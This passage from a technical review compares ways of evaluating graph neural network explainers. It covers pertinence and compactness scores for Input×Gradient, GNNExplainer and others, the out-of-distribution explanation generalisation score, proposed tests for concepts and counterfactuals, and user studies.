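Suppose C(k), the output probability after k deletions, falls to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 in the explainer's order and to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 in a random order. The explainer's order gives a lower probability at the first two steps and ties at the third. Ties count as losses, so the explainer's pertinence is 2/3, or about 0.67. The final score averages over many random orders, and a random explanation should score about 0.5, or less if there are many ties. For features, the method replaces values with those of a node from another class instead of deleting edges.

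A second measure, effective compactness, counts how many of these changes it takes to alter the prediction, up to 100. Fewer is better. These are the results for node classification:

| Explainer | Pertinence: features | Pertinence: edges | Changes: features | Changes: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
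| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 67.9 | 39.6 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

No explainer was best on every measure. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, because it scored close to the best and took only about 0.01 seconds. He, Mishne and colleagues note that simple gradient maps were a consistently strong baseline in earlier comparisons.

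GNNExplainer ranked edges hardly better than at random. Nerini and colleagues attribute this to random perturbations and a lack of access to the network's internals, but GNNExplainer uses the network's gradients to adjust its masks. A more likely reason is that it pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1, which leaves little information for ranking the edges it keeps.

Measuring pertinence still involves cutting up graphs, but the random deletions used for comparison damage them too, so some of the effect cancels out. The study tested only GCNs and graph attention networks, so it does not show whether the ranking holds for GINs. It will also be hard for outside researchers to repeat because the software is proprietary.

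### Scoring explanations by how well they generalise

A proposal from February 2026 tests explanations by using them to train new networks. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reason that a network guided towards the true cause of a label should hold up better when the data change. Their procedure has four steps:

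1. Train an ordinary network and run an explainer on it.
2. Find the most common connected subgraph among the highlighted parts, and mark every node that belongs to a copy of it as relevant.
3. Train a new network with a penalty for being sensitive to the other nodes.
4. Test both networks on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules.

The explanation generalisation score (EGS) is the relative improvement in accuracy:

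$$EGS=\frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{guided}}-\text{Perf}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\text{Perf}_{\text{ordinary}}}\times100\%$$

An increase from 80% to 84% gives an EGS of 5%. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks to test eight explainers, again all factual. With graph attention networks and the known correct explanations, the reported EGS was always positive, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. But each figure is the best result from three shifted test sets, which makes the gains look more reliable than they are.

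The explainers did less well. On a dataset of triangles, most had an EGS of zero because step 2 reduced their explanations to a path of three nodes. Such paths occur almost everywhere, so no node counted as irrelevant and the guidance had no effect. On molecules, Input×Gradient made the new network worse in two of the four reported settings.

That result does not contradict the recommendation of Nerini and colleagues, because EGS gives high scores to explanations that identify the true cause in the data. If the original network relies on a misleading pattern, an explainer that correctly identifies that pattern will guide the new network badly and get a low score. EGS is therefore closer to a motif test than to a fidelity test. It could help a scientist look for causes, but it is a poor way to audit a particular network.

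### Tests for concepts, counterfactuals and generated graphs

These benchmarks mainly test factual explanations, and their scores do not apply directly to the other families. For example, a concept explanation has no single highlighted part to remove, and completeness measures how well concepts predict labels, not whether the network uses them. But a similar approach would work for all three families. One could change real graphs in a way that should matter if the explanation is correct, and compare the effect with that of a control change.

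Researchers could test a concept by replacing its pattern with another of the same size, much as Proszewska and colleagues replaced atoms. If hydrogens are left out of the graph, changing the nitrogen of a nitro group to carbon gives a carboxyl group of the same shape, so the molecule stays intact. If the network uses the nitro concept, its "mutagenic" score should fall further than when a nitrogen elsewhere becomes carbon. The test would need several different replacements, because the score may also fall if the network treats the carboxyl group as evidence against mutagenicity. A logical rule is best tested on graphs that the network misclassifies, because a rule that merely follows the true labels will not match the network's output on them.

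Counterfactuals need a different test, because a valid one has already changed the network's prediction and running the network on it again adds nothing. The September 2026 comparison by Villia and colleagues also measured whether edits touched the planted motif, but that is a plausibility test. One could test whether a counterfactual reflects the network's general behavior by making the same edit to other graphs. Suppose removing a nitro group changes the prediction for one molecule. If removing it also changes the prediction for 80 of 100 other mutagens with that group, while removing another group of the same size changes it for 30, the network depends on nitro groups well beyond the original molecule. If the two numbers are similar, the counterfactual is still true of its own input but is weak evidence about how the network treats others.

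Wang and Shen argue that generated graphs can't be compared with a correct answer, because nobody knows which features the network has learned. They use the class score instead, but the generator searches for graphs with a high class score, so a high score mainly shows that the search worked. A more independent test is to attach the generated pattern to real graphs, as they did with their false motifs, and to attach an unrelated pattern of the same size as a control. Researchers should also remove the pattern from real graphs that contain it, to check whether the network's existing predictions depend on it.

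### Asking people

The user studies of GnnXemplar and ACE showed that people preferred text to subgraphs and could recognise the concepts, but they did not show that the explanations matched the models.

People's judgement of a picture is a particularly weak test of fidelity. He, Mishne and colleagues cite research on image classifiers in which some explainers produced little more than the outlines of objects, as an edge detector would. Such outlines can look convincing but reveal little about the classifier.

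Nerini and colleagues limit effective compactness to 100 changes because they consider a longer explanation too much for a person to inspect. Their software can also turn importance scores into sentences, such as a reason for refusing a loan, but they did not evaluate these sentences.

A more useful study would ask people to predict the network's output. One group would see graphs with the network's predictions, and another would see the same material with explanations added. Both groups would then predict the output for new graphs, including some that the network gets wrong. If the second group did better on the ones it gets wrong, they would have learned something about the network from the explanations that they could not have known from the task alone.
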